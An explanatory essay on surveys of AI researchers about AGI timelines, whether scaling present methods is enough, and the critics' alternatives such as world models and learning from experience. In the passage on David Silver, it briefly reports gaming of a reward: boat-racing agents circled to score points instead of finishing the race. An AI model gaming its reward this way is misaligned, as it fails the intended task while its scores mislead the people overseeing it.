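Most of the large surveys are about when AGI will arrive. The research group AI Impacts has run a series of them since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the fourth round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers surveyed gave 2042 as the year by which there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The survey's organisers say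 it isn't clear why the two dates are so far apart.

Neither date reveals what respondents think of scaling, because the chance of AGI by a given year is the sum of two others:

P(AGI by 2042) = P(present methods get there by 2042) + P(only a new idea gets there by 2042)

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive doesn't show whether the forecaster expects scaling to produce it. A researcher who gives a 50% chance by 2042 might attribute 40 percentage points to scaling and 10 to a new breakthrough, or the reverse if they expect a breakthrough in the 2030s. A researcher who gives a late date might still think that present networks would be enough, but expect the chips and electricity to take until 2070.

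Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a small poll by the news site Cybernews, which 103 authors of AI papers answered in the first nine days of October 2026. Of these respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are enough, and 26.2% said that they might be. Asked about timing, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

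Of the 103 respondents, 68 thought that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and 54 thought that it needs a breakthrough. These groups add up to 122, so at least 19 people gave both answers, which shows that a short timeline doesn't imply confidence in current methods. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 23 people said that AGI exists but only 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it.

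The share who thought a breakthrough was necessary is lower than AAAI's 76%, but this is weak evidence that opinion has moved towards scaling. The poll has a margin of error of about ten points and included "might be enough" as an answer. It also defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those the system was trained for.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median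 expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047.

This question is about what other panelists will one day believe, which is easy to misreport. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had already revised an earlier report that misreported this kind of question, after the blogger titotal explained the error.

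### What the critics would build instead

The best-known critics of scaling disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun said in 2025, before he left Meta, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He argues that errors compound as language models write, and he also objects to what they learn from. He thinks a system needs a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change and what its actions will do, and should learn it largely from sights and sounds.

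The publication Transformer describes Yann LeCun's proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A language model predicts the next token, whereas JEPA compresses its input into a more abstract summary and makes predictions at that level. In a video of a falling glass, for example, it would need to predict that the glass will break, but not where every splinter will land. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and plan ahead. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, moved particular objects on command although it had never seen them before.

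Results from language models don't settle whether LeCun is right. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board suggests that predicting tokens can produce a world model. But Transformer also describes networks that learned to give almost perfect driving directions in New York even though they represented the city with nonsensical routes. There is even less evidence that world models could replace language models. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that makes world models, calls today's general-purpose ones "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They will need far more data to improve, so LeCun's approach would have to scale as well.

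David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, wants systems to learn from experience without imitating people. He studied under Sutton, and his plan is in the spirit of the Bitter Lesson. His main evidence is AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing any human games and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. But outside games like chess, someone has to decide what to reward, and that choice can go wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to score points by going in circles instead of finishing the race.

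Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the move to scale with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. He now calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His reason is that training is already so large. His position is milder than LeCun's because it allows for the possibility that the next idea will be a new way of training much the same networks.

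None of these critics is mainly asking for more built-in knowledge. LeCun would change what a network predicts and divide the system into parts, but the system would still learn about objects and causes from data. Silver would remove even the human knowledge that a language model gets from its training text. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, does want more structure. He compares a language model to a net that has holes no matter how densely it is woven. He doubts that a fixed network can invent anything truly new, so he wants to join the model to a graph of concepts that can change after training.

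Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, says that its system was asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet of material and proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar answer, which looked passable to them, though they admit they aren't experts. Scientists have published work on such lattices for decades, so the example doesn't show that the system's added structure was necessary.

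### Inside the laboratories

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. These are again beliefs about dates, so someone who expects their employer to find new methods every year could give the same answers as someone who thinks no new methods are necessary.

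Few prominent people state the strong scaling claim without qualification. Dario Amodei came close when he played down cleverness and new methods. The *Nature* comment argues that present methods have already produced general intelligence, which implies that they are enough. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is much less certain. He says existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", but gives a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, to study new architectures. Companies can afford to fund both scaling and research into new methods, so their spending on scale doesn't show that they think scale is enough.

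Laboratory staff also tend to expect AI to take over more of the research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than laboratory staff that this would lead to explosive growth. The possibility of automated research makes AAAI's question ambiguous. If a scaled-up language model discovered a new architecture that then reached general intelligence, scaling would have been enough, but only by producing a replacement for the transformer.

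Everyone in this debate has something to gain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the models whose future is in dispute. The critics have investors too. LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised over $1 billion, and Unreasonable Labs has raised $13.5 million. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding. Academics usually can't afford to train the largest models, and their work matters more if new ideas are needed.

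These interests also affect who appears in the surveys. Two-thirds of AAAI's respondents were academics. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and its organisers think staff at the leading companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less there. Staff see models before release, so they may know more than outsiders, but people who doubt that AI will matter much are also less likely to take a job at Anthropic. Neither Anthropic's survey nor the academic ones can correct for this selection bias.

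### How well expert opinion keeps up

Respondents to the AAAI survey answered before models had made any real progress on ARC-AGI-2, and AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its survey results. Both surveys therefore better reflect what researchers thought about the systems of 2024 than what they think now.

Researchers' forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys have moved earlier. The date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change came when the survey expanded from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. If the earlier forecasts had properly accounted for likely progress, later ones should have moved in both directions. The shift toward earlier dates suggests that progress kept surprising the respondents, although excitement about chatbots could have had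 the same effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast the length of software task, in human working time, that AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time. METR, a research organisation, measures this as a model's "time horizon". The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which raised the record by more than four-fifths of the increase expected by the end of the year.

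The same experts gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Together, the two medians imply that the horizon will more than double in 2026 and then take about four more years to do so again. That slowdown might happen, but the experts' forecast for 2026 already looks too low. This is only one forecast about one benchmark, and software tasks are unusually easy to check automatically. The apparent underestimate is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show whether scaling or new methods will bring the date forward.

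Nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field therefore has no track record to show whose judgement to trust, and that wording alone can shift a forecast date by ten to fifteen years under the same definition. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty. A clearer definition would therefore remove only some of the disagreement.

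The surveys show that experts disagree, so neither side can claim a consensus. Beyond that, the experts' reasons matter more than the percentages because other people can test them. Researchers could make their reasons easier to test by naming a task that they expect larger versions of present models to still fail at in two years. Others could then check that prediction long before 2050.
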